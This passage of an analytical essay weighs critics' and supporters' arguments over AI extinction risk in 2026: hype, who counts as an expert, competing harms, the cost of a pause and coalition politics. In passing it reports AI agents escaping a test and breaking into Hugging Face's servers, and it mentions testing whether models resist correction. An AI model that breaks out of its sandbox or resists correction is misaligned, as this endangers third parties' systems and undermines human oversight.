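He may be right about inner goals, but a system doesn't need them to cause damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's servers were at the same risk whether the agents wanted something or only behaved as though they did. It is more useful to ask whether the behaviour will continue in new circumstances, which testers can investigate without deciding what a machine wants. People who believe the machines are dangerous can also blame the companies that make them. Coxon's thread, for example, was mainly an accusation against two named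 companies.

In at least one small claim, a company has tried to shift responsibility to its machine, as Gebru fears, and a tribunal has rejected the argument. Jake Moffatt, a Canadian whose grandmother had died, relied on Air Canada's chatbot when it told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal, in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

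Public warnings could even make a company easier to sue for negligence, because plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the company's lawyers would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Public opinion may be easier to influence. In a 2020 study, Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people to divide the credit for a picture made with AI. Participants gave less credit to the artist who had used the program when it was described as an agent instead of a tool. The study was about a user's credit for a picture, though, so the result may not extend to a developer's liability for harm. Researchers could test this by describing the Hugging Face break-in to one group as the work of rogue agents and to another as a badly sealed test, then asking both groups how much OpenAI should pay.

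### Who counts as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball, in an essay for Prospect, finds it strange that a junior researcher's resignation set off a worldwide panic. He complains that reporters assumed the people who build the technology must understand it best, and so hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger had reached their conclusions. He thinks the industry has spent years encouraging this belief by presenting itself as a group of geniuses whose work no one else can understand. In his view, the media treat insiders with "wide-eyed credulity", whether they predict paradise or doom, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". He quotes Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wants many more kinds of expert to take part.

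Coxon and Hubinger are good sources on what people inside Anthropic believe, but their jobs give them no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous system or how hard it is to spread a virus. Ball's criticism is fair when reporters treat such insiders as experts on those questions. He is less convincing when he describes the fear as the industry's own story, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell work at universities and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely.

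Universities aren't fully independent of the AI industry. The AI Now Institute argues that companies shape research through their strong presence at leading conferences and their control of the computing power that large models need. Academics who want to study the most capable systems often have to ask a company for access.

The coverage included some sceptics. A CNN report republished by Scripps News quoted Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, and Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford. Lin said that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, pointed out that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that such weapons are rare partly because of laws and controls on supplies.

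Khlaaf mainly objects that claims nobody could prove wrong resemble religious arguments. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline of 2036, but humanity's survival until then would hardly count against it. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives, their confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because survival was likely either way.

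Parts of the story are easier to test. Researchers can measure how much AI research a model does without help and check whether it resists correction. If models kept doing little research alone and accepting correction, the case for a high estimate would weaken. Khlaaf's criticism applies best to the claim that AI could use methods no human can imagine, because no fact about laboratories or missile silos could count against that claim. Gebru's claim about share sales has a similar weakness.

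### Which harms are the real ones

Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Seymour worries about damage in war, health and education. Ball lists stolen intellectual property, lost jobs and the power of an industry that seems to care less and less about privacy or democracy.

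Alex Turner's case suggests that people don't have to choose between these concerns and worrying about extinction. He left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, though he still ranks extinction as the greater danger.

The journalist Kelsey Piper replies more broadly that the harms critics call "real" have moved towards those that safety researchers predicted. Ball's list partly supports her, since it includes malicious people using AI to disrupt the internet and perhaps to help make biological weapons, both once standard examples of speculative risk. But critics still make their older complaints about labour and copyright, and a prediction of AI-assisted hacking can come true without making extinction likely.

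Some left-wing critics of the industry also think that the argument about hype misses the point. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, worry that it is "dangerously inadequate" to call doom talk advertising when officials are already revoking visas because of what AI tools flag. Gebru prefers to talk about "faulty, unreliable systems", and a faulty system can do a great deal of harm if a government trusts it. A faulty system can also be powerful, as when agents that failed to stay inside their test broke into Hugging Face.

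Talk of national security may also draw attention away from such harms. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. She said talk of rivalry between countries, like talk of autonomous machines, leaves discrimination and concentrated power in the background. Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's remit fits this complaint better than the one about doom, because ministers cited security to justify it.

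### The complaint about lost benefits

Investors and executives often say that talk of doom crowds out discussion of AI's benefits. Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He thought that about 90 per cent of the messaging was apocalyptic or pessimistic, and that it was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. His complaint counts against the idea that fear helps sell AI, since few people have more to gain from AI sales than he does.

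His 90 per cent seems to be a figure of speech. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles in the 27-country news study, which included only articles about AI's negative effects. The Pew figures show that Americans are pessimistic, but fear of extinction need not be the reason. Salon's writer attributes their pessimism to data centres, surveillance and the use of AI in war.

The benefits do matter when someone proposes a pause. If AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, a pause that delayed them by a year would result in a million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 8,300. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk. Huang's side therefore needs an estimate of p(doom) as much as Hubinger's does, unless it can show that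 a pause wouldn't reduce the risk at all.

### A broader coalition

When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they announced a follow-up essay in favour of a "big tent" safety movement. They object to a culture that puts superintelligence at the centre of safety, which they think harms a broader idea of what safety involves. They don't think forecasters mean to mislead anyone.

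Transformer had argued for a broader movement in April 2026, mostly on practical grounds. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mainly white men, with signs that few passers-by would have understood. In a 2025 survey, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw far bigger crowds. He sees these issues as symptoms of the same problem that worries safety researchers, which is that a small group of investors and executives is accountable to nobody.

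Coxon's thread has since drawn a huge audience, so extinction may interest more people than McCoy expected. But reading a post takes much less effort than attending a protest, and few voters name AI among their most important issues.

The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees with the strategy. He fears that a movement that takes up every concern about AI would end up dropping extinction risk, because the demands that attract a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He would rather rely on the credibility of experts and the public's general support for regulation. Many safety researchers have shared his fear that ordinary concerns would push existential risk out of legislation, which is the reverse of the critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts from ordinary concerns.

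The two groups can work towards the same result, as they did in 2025 when both opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws. But then they only had to stop something they both disliked. If they jointly supported a bill with protections for job applicants and inspections of frontier models, and senators offered to pass only one of the two measures, they would have to choose between them.
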